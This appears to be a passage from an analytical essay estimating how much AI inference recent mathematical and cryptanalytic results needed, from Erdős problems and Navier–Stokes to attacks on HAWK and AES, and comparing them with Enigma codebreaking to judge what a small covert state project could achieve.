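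OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total price of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, at the rates OpenAI charges for Sol. That is an average of about $200 per result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent up to $2,000 on each problem. But Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026), that all ten combined cost less than $2,000. These figures cover only finding the arguments. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into Lean, which took further computing.

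Rybin puts the price of GPT-5.5's output at $30 per million tokens. If Sol costs about the same, $200 pays for fewer than seven million tokens, which one copy could write in two days. A server running 20 copies could write the tokens for all ten results in about a day. These conversions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even if the work took ten times as long, one server could finish it in a couple of weeks.

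A larger release followed in October, from a newer internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough public service. Rybin guesses that Pro runs between 5 and 100 copies of a model in parallel. If so, an average result took between 15 and 300 hours of one copy's time, and 20 copies could produce it in 45 minutes to 15 hours.

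A few copies can clearly produce a breakthrough, though some efforts have used hundreds or thousands of agents. It is much harder to tell from announcements how often a few copies succeed.

### Reporting bias

The mathematician Terence Tao gave the main reason for caution in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Statisticians call this reporting bias. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model tried.

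OpenAI called its ten results of August "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had attempted. Suppose it tried 300 problems at $200 each and solved ten. The tokens for the ten solutions would cost $2,000, but the whole project would cost $60,000, or $6,000 per solved problem. The true figure would be higher, since failed attempts tend to run until the budget is gone. The October release improved on this by including statistics on attempted problems.

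The zeta result raises the same doubt. Anthropic described one employee's challenge to Claude, but it would have had little reason to write about any equally ambitious challenges from other employees that produced no results.

Adamczewski and Bloom list other gaps in this kind of evidence. Companies often leave out how much computing they used and what help mathematicians gave. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. The evidence lacked a test with the problems and budget fixed beforehand and every failure reported.

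### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a test on September 1. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still unsolved. He picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

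Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, and it could delegate work to subagents. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Astra's failed attempts each had a budget of $300 but actually spent between $545 and $572, because the testers at first charged its work at Sol's prices, which are about half of Astra's. The $300 limit therefore doesn't explain why those attempts failed.

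The test is stricter than ordinary mathematics because a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses earlier theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A covert project could skip Lean and ask mathematicians to read the proofs, but it would have to trust every reviewer, and it could need many. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models on research problems, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days in October to grade five systems' answers to ten problems.

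Adamczewski and Bloom calculate the expected cost of a solution by dividing the price of an attempt by the success rate:

$300 ÷ 0.03 = $10,000

They call this cost modest for an important open problem, and it is negligible for a state. If Astra's output costs about $60 per million tokens, twice the price assumed for Sol above, $300 buys at most five million tokens. A server running 20 copies could then attempt all 68 conjectures in about five days and, at Astra's success rate, would solve two of them.

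### One problem chosen in advance

The $10,000 figure is useful to somebody who would be happy with a solution to any problem on the list, but it can be badly wrong for somebody who needs a particular one solved.

A 3% success rate could mean that every problem is equally hard for the model and each attempt has a 3% chance of success. A state could then pick the problem it cared about, keep trying, and expect to pay about $10,000 for a solution. The same rate could also mean that the model can always solve two of the 68 problems and can never solve the rest. The average cost per solution would be the same, but the state's chosen problem would have a 3% chance of being solved on the first attempt, for $300, and a 97% chance of never being solved.

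Epoch AI's further attempts help show which situation is closer to the truth. With larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. The table counts all attempts, including the benchmark run.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
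| 74 | colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | trees inside dense networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | various | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts. Ten of the successes were on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time. If every attempt had had the same chance, the successes would probably have been spread over a dozen or more problems. Most of the other problems seem to have been far beyond Astra. This pattern is clear, although the exact rates mean little because the attempts varied in budget and set-up.

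Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. In May, Rybin suspected this was mostly because the model could solve 0.4% of the problems, rather than because it could solve any problem 0.4% of the time, but called for more experiments.

Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts. A problem with a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt will remain unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time, so more attempts might solve a few of the 56 unsolved problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, which at the prices assumed here is less than two months of work for one server, so a covert project could afford many more attempts than Epoch AI made.

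On this evidence, a state that chose one problem of this difficulty would have had roughly a 7% chance (5 in 68) that Astra could solve it within a few attempts. Spending more money would have raised that chance slowly, if at all. The state also would not know when to stop, because after ten failures it could not tell whether an eleventh attempt had a fair chance of success or none.

A better model would probably raise the success rate faster. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, only the newest solved any of the conjectures. A state whose only model is the one it hid cannot count on gains from newer models. Unless it can improve its model or obtain a newer one, the model may remain unable to solve the harder problems.

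The zeta result is an example of solving a different problem from the one chosen. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got a better bound. Mathematicians were glad of it because they value progress almost anywhere in their subject. A state that wants to read one rival's messages has much less use for a theorem about a related question.

A sensible covert project would therefore draw up a list of valuable questions. If it had ten, each with an independent 7% chance of being answered, the chance of answering at least one would be just over half. A state may not have ten such questions, and nobody knows whether they would be as hard as Bloom's selection, or harder. Choosing them also takes skill that these tests do not measure. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research.

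### Better models and more attempts

First Proof's October test used ten research problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages, so they were known in advance to be manageable. GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much.

The problems here cost $3.60 each, compared with $10,000 for each Erdős solution, partly because the Erdős problems are harder but also because the problems here had answers within reach. A state occasionally knows that an answer is within reach, for instance when a rival has visibly done something it wants to copy, but more often it will have to guess.

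Model quality made a larger difference than the extra spending. First Proof also tested a system that used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The system cost about $2,000 to run, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. A covert project relying on a downloaded model in October 2026 would have had the same problem, and more chips would probably not have solved it.

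## The Navier–Stokes proof and its ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, using about 1,700 times as many copies as Anthropic had needed for its zeta-function result. A hundred copies working a hundred times as long would write as much text as OpenAI's ten thousand. If the extra time can make up for the missing copies, the result doesn't count against a small covert project.

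The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous and ignoring its molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and asked for a proof of any one of four statements. According to statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid, and according to C and D, it can break down under a smooth outside force.

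OpenAI's system proved C and D. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making very large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the proof has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules. A state would gain little from owning the proof, but it gives a rare measure of how much inference a very hard problem can take.

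### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups received statements A and B to prove, and others received C and D.

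One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. The result surprised OpenAI, which then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from.

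The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents active at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

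The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Over 88 hours (316,800 seconds), that makes

130,000,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 316,800) = 41 tokens a second per agent

or about 10,300 running copies. The rate per agent is approximate, because some agents joined late. The Euler solution can't have been ready before hour 50, which left at most 38 hours for the agents that started from it. If they wrote nearly everything in that time, each wrote up to 95 tokens a second. The average number of copies over the whole run is the same either way.

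### The bill and the chips

Quanta reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the company's executives also put it in the "millions of dollars".

The model was not on sale, so the nearest public price is the $50 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*, which is below the $60 assumed earlier. At that price, 130 billion tokens cost $6.5 million, or $3.25 million at the half-price rate for work that can wait. Willison calculated $15 million for the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems. These figures leave out the cost of the tokens the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model costs more or less to run than Astra.

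OpenAI did not say how many chips it used. At the most cautious rate in the earlier table, 20 copies per eight H200s, the run needed about 510 servers, or 4,100 chips. At the rate of DeepSeek's own service, 220 chips would have been enough, though OpenAI's model may well be larger than DeepSeek's. The reported cost suggests a higher number. If "several million" means $3 million and an hour on one chip costs $3, both guesses, OpenAI used a million chip-hours, or about 11,000 chips for 88 hours.

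A few thousand to about 10,000 chips is therefore a reasonable guess. Even this run, with its ten thousand agents, might have fitted into a medium-sized hidden data centre near the limit of reliable satellite detection, which is also about 10,000 chips. It would have needed the site for less than four days.

The Euler result needed far less computation than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI did not publish a separate token count for it, but 100 agents writing 40 tokens a second for 50 hours would produce 720 million tokens. Running those 100 copies would take five servers at the cautious rate. The Euler question had been open about as long as the Navier–Stokes one, and Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem mentions it.

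### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Anthropic published a different kind of project, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude's task was to write a known proof in Lean, including a great deal of earlier mathematics that nobody had yet translated.

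Claude did this in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, Tianyi Peng. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It took about six billion output tokens, so

6,000,000,000 ÷ (40 × 950,400) = 158 copies

or about eight servers. Anthropic describes the workforce as "dozens" of agents, each of which must have written well over 40 tokens a second or run several streams at once.

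The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and how they depend on each other. An agent can use the graph to choose its next theorem. Once a statement is in the graph, one agent can work on proving it while another uses it to prove something else. Published mathematics supplied the overall plan, so the work could be divided almost from the start.

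The method also works on a small scale. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to write a proof of Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Two mathematicians and a year of work

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's work turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Willison, they had spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and Codex. Progress was slow until a breakthrough on August 15. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They announced it late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

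Alpöge and Buckmaster's method came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) describes it, the method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples, which the existing flow amplifies until they dominate and can amplify the next set. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this to produce singularities, but only with a rough outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, made the force smooth. Quanta reports that OpenAI's effort also relied heavily on the Spanish pair's ideas. No token count includes the years of human work behind those ideas.

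Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the drafts that he and Alpöge put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that its own proofs are very different. The company says it is unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes singularity with no outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. It is stronger because a fluid that breaks down by itself also satisfies statement C, where the outside force can be zero, and disproves statement A, which OpenAI's proof had left open. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), Alpöge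 and Buckmaster stated that Claude proved the result under their guidance. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy, which is to numerically find an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

The pair's computing use is not public, so it is unknown how many tokens their guidance saved. They also had better models in November than at the start, which may explain their sudden progress after a slow year just as well as anything they learned. Their work shows that two experts with AI tools can reach results of this size without ten thousand agents, if they have months to work.

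### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, three months after Claude's attempt had produced only a better bound on the zeros. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community confirmed the next day that it was correct. Tao notes that Alpöge used an internal AI model.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified "toy setting". He guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the full proof on November 16, 41 days later.

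Alpöge did not disclose how much computing he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The source is a personal blog, but no figure appears to have been published since.

The tokens needed to write the Lean can be roughly estimated from the Fermat project, which used about 460 per line. At that rate, 17 million lines would take 7.8 billion tokens, or 55 copies writing for all 41 days. If Claude wrote most of the Lean in the final week, the number of copies would be several times higher. Finding the proof took additional tokens, and that number could be small or enormous. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore poor evidence on whether such work needs few copies or many.

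### A hundred copies for a year

The table shows how long the other three efforts would take smaller teams, assuming each team would have to write the same number of tokens. The Euler count is the estimate above.

| Effort | Output tokens | Time taken | Average copies | Time for 100 copies | Time for 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | about 0.7 billion | 50 hours | 100 | 50 hours | 10 days |
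| Fermat in Lean | 6 billion | 11 days | 160 | 17 days | 3 months |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 88 hours | 10,300 | 1 year | 5 years |

A hundred copies need about five servers at the cautious rate, so a very small site could do the work in the Navier–Stokes row if its owner can wait a year.

In principle, a small team can always do a large team's work by taking turns. To imitate 10,000 agents with a hundred copies, the servers run a hundred agents for a few minutes, save their contexts to disk, and load the next hundred. At 70 KB per token, the figure given earlier for a DeepSeek-style model, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 GB. Storing 10,000 of them would take 90 terabytes, which ordinary disks can hold. Each agent still receives the same messages in the same order, but the whole run takes about a hundred times as long.

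Going the other way is harder, since some reasoning has to wait for other reasoning. Let *W* be the total number of tokens in a project, *D* the number in its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and *n* the number of copies. A standard result in parallel computing then says that, with sensible scheduling,

time in seconds ≤ (*W* ÷ *n* + *D*) ÷ 40

The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote a total (*W*) of 130 billion tokens. The longest chain (*D*) cannot have been longer than one agent could write in 88 hours, which is 13 million tokens at the average rate. With a hundred copies, each would have to write 1.3 billion tokens (*W* ÷ *n*). That would take about a year, and the longest chain would add at most four days. If some agents wrote twice as fast as the average, the chain could add up to about a week.

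With a million copies, *W* ÷ *n* falls to 130,000 tokens, less than an hour of writing. But if *D* really was close to 13 million, the run would still have taken more than three days. The need to reason in sequence therefore mainly slows very large fleets. It makes little difference to a small team, which is already slow because each copy has so much to write.

### What OpenAI could split and what had to wait

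Much of the Navier–Stokes effort was search, which is easy to divide. Different groups could test different statements and approaches without knowing what the others were doing. Even within groups, agents seem to have worked alone most of the time. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, and wrote an average of 48,000 tokens per message.

However, the Euler solution had to come first. OpenAI regarded Navier–Stokes as its most promising problem only after seeing that solution, and the agents started from it. The groups also needed to develop insights before they could share them. A small project can follow the same order, and the important first step took only about 100 agents.

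Some mathematics is hard to divide even when the strategy is clear. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) builds a singularity from an infinite sequence of waves, each of which amplifies the next. The growth periods get shorter, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. Each wave must both grow enough and end up pointing the right way to amplify the next. One agent could not work out the growth while another worked out the direction, because both depend on how the same wave turns. A hundred agents could try a hundred designs, but each design would still need one agent to think it through as a whole.

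The small team might not need all 130 billion tokens. Some of OpenAI's groups were trying to prove statement A, which Alpöge and Buckmaster later showed to be false. A team that tried one approach at a time could stop as soon as one worked, and good mathematicians could steer it away from poor approaches.

A hidden project might also need far more time, because OpenAI switched to a better model during the run and has not said how much the switch mattered. If the proof depended on the newer model, a project with only the older one might still be searching after many years.

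The strongest reason to doubt the year-long version is that nobody could have known beforehand that a year would be enough. OpenAI worked on all the open Millennium problems at once, saw which one it was making progress on, and moved its agents there. A hundred copies would need nearly two and a half years to get through the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems. A small project would have to pick one problem and keep going for months with no sign that it had picked well. A failed attempt would use up a year of the small project's time, compared with four days of OpenAI's.

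The small project would also have to keep its subject secret for that whole time. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for others to find it with AI agents. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working for almost a year when the rumour about them reached OpenAI, which had its Navier–Stokes proof four days later.

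## Weaknesses in ciphers, found by Claude and by Bletchley Park

Unlike a proof about fluids, a mathematical flaw in a rival's cipher might let a state read the rival's messages. Cryptanalysis, the search for such flaws, is a branch of mathematics, so it suits a small hidden project. Its long history shows how much work can remain after someone has the idea for an attack.

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. An attacker can always try every key, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys, so a 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values. Cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone finds an attack that takes noticeably fewer operations than the designers intended, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe and so be useless to a spy who wants to read messages.

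### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found by one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview. The first is on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. The American standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as protection against future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

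HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a disguised grid, and the secret key removes the disguise. A symmetry of a grid is a movement that leaves it looking the same, such as a quarter turn of squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Claude found one, and it greatly reduces the number of possibilities an attacker has to search.

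The expected number of operations needed to attack HAWK's smallest key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At a billion operations a second, the attack would take about five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's key size would have to double to restore the security originally claimed for it, and the scheme would then lose much of its appeal.

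Several agents worked on the problem together. One considered the crucial idea but rejected it too early, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave project management advice. The work took about 60 hours, including checking, and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

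Anthropic gave no token count for HAWK. The second attack cost about the same and took a billion output tokens. If HAWK took as many, then

1,000,000,000 ÷ (40 × 216,000) = 116 copies

or about six servers at the cautious rate of 20 copies each.

### One guess fewer in AES

The second attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The common version, AES-128, scrambles data in ten similar rounds. Nobody can break all ten, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Claude attacked a seven-round version.

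The best earlier attacks on seven rounds used a method called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker calculates part of the scrambling in advance, stores the results in an enormous table, works on the rest separately, and looks for a match. At one stage the attacker had to try all 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same whichever value is correct, just as the total of a hand of cards is the same whatever order they are in. The attacker therefore no longer has to guess the value.

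The fingerprint, which Claude named the Möbius Bridge, takes longer to calculate. Claude made up for this by saving time elsewhere, and the final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on the measure.

Claude was reluctant to start. In its first runs it concluded that AES had been studied too thoroughly for anyone to improve on the known attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, mostly telling Claude to stick with AES and aim higher. In all, Claude wrote a billion tokens in roughly a week:

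1,000,000,000 ÷ (40 × 604,800) = 41 copies

Two or three servers could have done that.

### Why no system broke, and a month of checking

HAWK is only a candidate, and no system in use relies on it. Seven-round AES exists only for research. The attack on it also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. At a billion messages a second, that would take almost 100,000 times the age of the universe.

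Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough to judge the result and write it up. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it can be run from start to finish. Claude also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. A researcher can test an attack like that by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it.

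Checking is less of an obstacle for a hidden project than the month spent on it suggests, because a state that wants to read messages needs an attack it can actually run, and those attacks are the easiest to check. An attack that would occupy a large computer for months is harder to test. The state could try it on a smaller version of the cipher, but the full version might behave differently.

These results are weaker evidence of whether Claude could break a cipher chosen in advance, for the same reasons as with the open mathematical problems. Anthropic describes the two as its strongest attacks so far. Its attempts on three other well-known designs, including the SHA-1 hash function, produced improvements of less than tenfold.

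### The lattice papers

In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work with an unreleased model. One contains a new attack on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use such lattices. Post-quantum standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most older systems if anyone built one large enough. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers increase confidence in a slower alternative.

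The attack itself needs a large quantum computer. Its cost grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* × log₂ *n*) = 2^(*c* × (log₂ *n*)²)

where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice and *c* depends on how many blocks there are. The best earlier attacks were exponential, so doubling *n* roughly doubled the exponent in their cost. With the new attack, going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 raises the exponent only from 64*c* to 81*c*, about a quarter. For very large *n*, the new attack must eventually win.

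The standards keep *n* at 256 rather than making it very large, and add more blocks for more security, which makes *c* larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations on the smallest standard keys. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Other known attacks need far fewer operations, but even those are impractical.

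CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will help at real key sizes. A state that had secretly found the attack could not use it to read anything new. At most, the state would have had an early reason to choose other systems for secrets it wanted to keep for decades.

### The findings nobody published

Two days after the papers appeared, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum systems at once. NIST (2026) also called for a faster switch and said it remained confident in its new standards.

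Britain's cyber agency confirmed that this discovery was separate from the lattice attack. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

The companies have not named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness probably concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites and messaging programs use to agree on keys and sign data. The NSA tells operators to look for these curves but accepts larger curves and RSA, an older system, as stopgaps. The inference is reasonable, but Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't call the listed methods broken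 in the guidance, and that none of them was approved for those networks anyway.

The cost of running the attack matters most for a small project. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" may mean that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing. If so, the discovery is a modern example of an idea that is useless without a great deal of machinery. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how many copies of the model it took to make the discovery.

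### Three Polish mathematicians and nine thousand staff

The best-documented case of a secret break is Enigma, the machine that Germany's armed forces used to encrypt radio messages in the Second World War. Each key press sent a current through three rotors, which turned as the operator typed, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. Operators changed the settings every day. With three rotors chosen from five and ten plugboard cables, the number of possible settings was

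60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20

or about 2^67. The first factor counts the choices and orders of rotors, the second their starting positions, and the third the ways of connecting the plugboard.

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the military machine at the end of 1932, with some help from key lists that a German official had sold to French intelligence. With Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, he then developed ways to find the daily settings. One relied on a pattern in the first six letters of the day's messages. The pattern depended on the rotors but not on the plugboard, so the Poles could ignore more than 99.99% of the settings. Claude's fingerprint for AES serves the same kind of purpose.

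At the time Enigma came with only three rotors, which gave 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 cases. The Poles took over a year to catalogue them all. In late 1937 the Germans replaced a component, which made the catalogue useless. After another change, the Poles built six search machines, one for each order of the rotors. In December 1938 the Germans introduced two more rotors, which raised the number of orders from 6 to 60. The Poles still understood Enigma, but they now needed about ten times as much equipment, more than they could afford. In July 1939 they gave everything they knew to Britain and France.

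At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a more general machine, the bombe. It needed a crib, a correct guess at some of the words in a message, such as the opening of a routine weather report. The bombe tested whether each rotor position could have turned the crib into the intercepted letters, and a single contradiction could rule out trillions of plugboard settings at once. That left about a million rotor settings to search, but each of the many German networks had its own daily key.

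Britain had about 210 bombes by the end of the war, and roughly 1,700 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service worked on them. The US Navy built about 120 more. Thousands of radio operators at intercept stations wrote down the coded messages, often through heavy interference. Bletchley Park employed about 9,000 people in early 1945, many of whom translated, indexed and distributed the results.

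| Part of the work | People and machines | What a few copies of a model could do today |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the mathematical ideas | a handful, including Rejewski, Turing and Welchman | much of it, if the flaw is within the model's reach |
| Searching for each day's key | about 330 bombes and their operators | write the program, which then needs computers to run on |
| Intercepting messages | thousands of radio operators | almost nothing |
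| Translating and indexing | thousands of staff | most of it, for a modest volume of messages |

The last row shows the largest change since the 1940s. In 1943 Bletchley Park was decrypting about 84,000 Enigma messages a month, most of them short. If a translation with a brief note takes 200 tokens, a month's messages would take about 17 million tokens, which one running copy could write in five days. A state would still need people who knew which details mattered, and modern traffic is vastly larger, so twenty copies could read only a selection. But the state could do without thousands of clerks and translators, any of whom might reveal the secret.

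Even with all this equipment, Bletchley Park suddenly lost access to almost all messages from German submarines in the Atlantic when the submarines began using a fourth rotor in February 1942. It regained access ten months later, largely thanks to codebooks that British sailors took from a sinking submarine, U-559, and that reasoning alone could not have supplied.

Harry Hinsley, who led the official history of wartime British intelligence, judged that the codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test this estimate, but few historians doubt that the gain was large. The few mathematicians were indispensable, but their work alone would have changed very little.

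### Using a break without giving it away

A rival who learns of a break will change the cipher, and any action based on decrypted messages gives the rival a clue. In 1927, British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament and won the argument for breaking off relations. Moscow then switched to one-time pads, which use each key only once and are unbreakable if used correctly, so Britain could no longer read the telegrams.

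During the war the British were more careful. When decrypted Enigma messages revealed the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the convoy's crews to see before the attack, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. The German navy investigated several times how the Allies were finding its submarines, and kept concluding that Enigma was safe.

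The decision can be put as a simple rule. Let *V* be the value of everything the state still expects to learn from the break, and *p* the chance that acting on a message will expose it. Acting makes sense only if

gain from acting > *p* × *V*

If *V* is 100 and *p* is 5%, the state should ignore any opportunity worth less than 5. If it acts on everything above that, it will lose the source after 20 actions on average. A more valuable break requires the state to pass up more opportunities to keep it. Such a break is therefore suited to a few rare, very valuable uses, such as learning a rival's real position before a negotiation, and poorly suited to everyday operations.

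A state that finds a flaw in a widely used cipher can also reveal the discovery by protecting itself. It probably relies on that cipher too, and another country might find the same flaw, but outsiders may notice if it moves its own systems off the cipher. Valsorda identified a likely target within hours of the NSA's advisory, just by comparing the list of methods to replace with the list of acceptable stopgaps. A hidden project would have to leave its own government exposed or invent an innocent reason for the change. In 2026, the general move to post-quantum systems would be a good excuse, at least for flaws in older methods.

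### Which breaks a small project could use

The number of operations per key matters most. The table assumes each chip can do ten billion operations a second, which is a rough guess because the operations in a real attack vary widely.

| Operations per key | One server of eight chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | 3 seconds | almost no time |
| 2^50 | 4 hours | 11 seconds |
| 2^64 | 7 years | 2 days |
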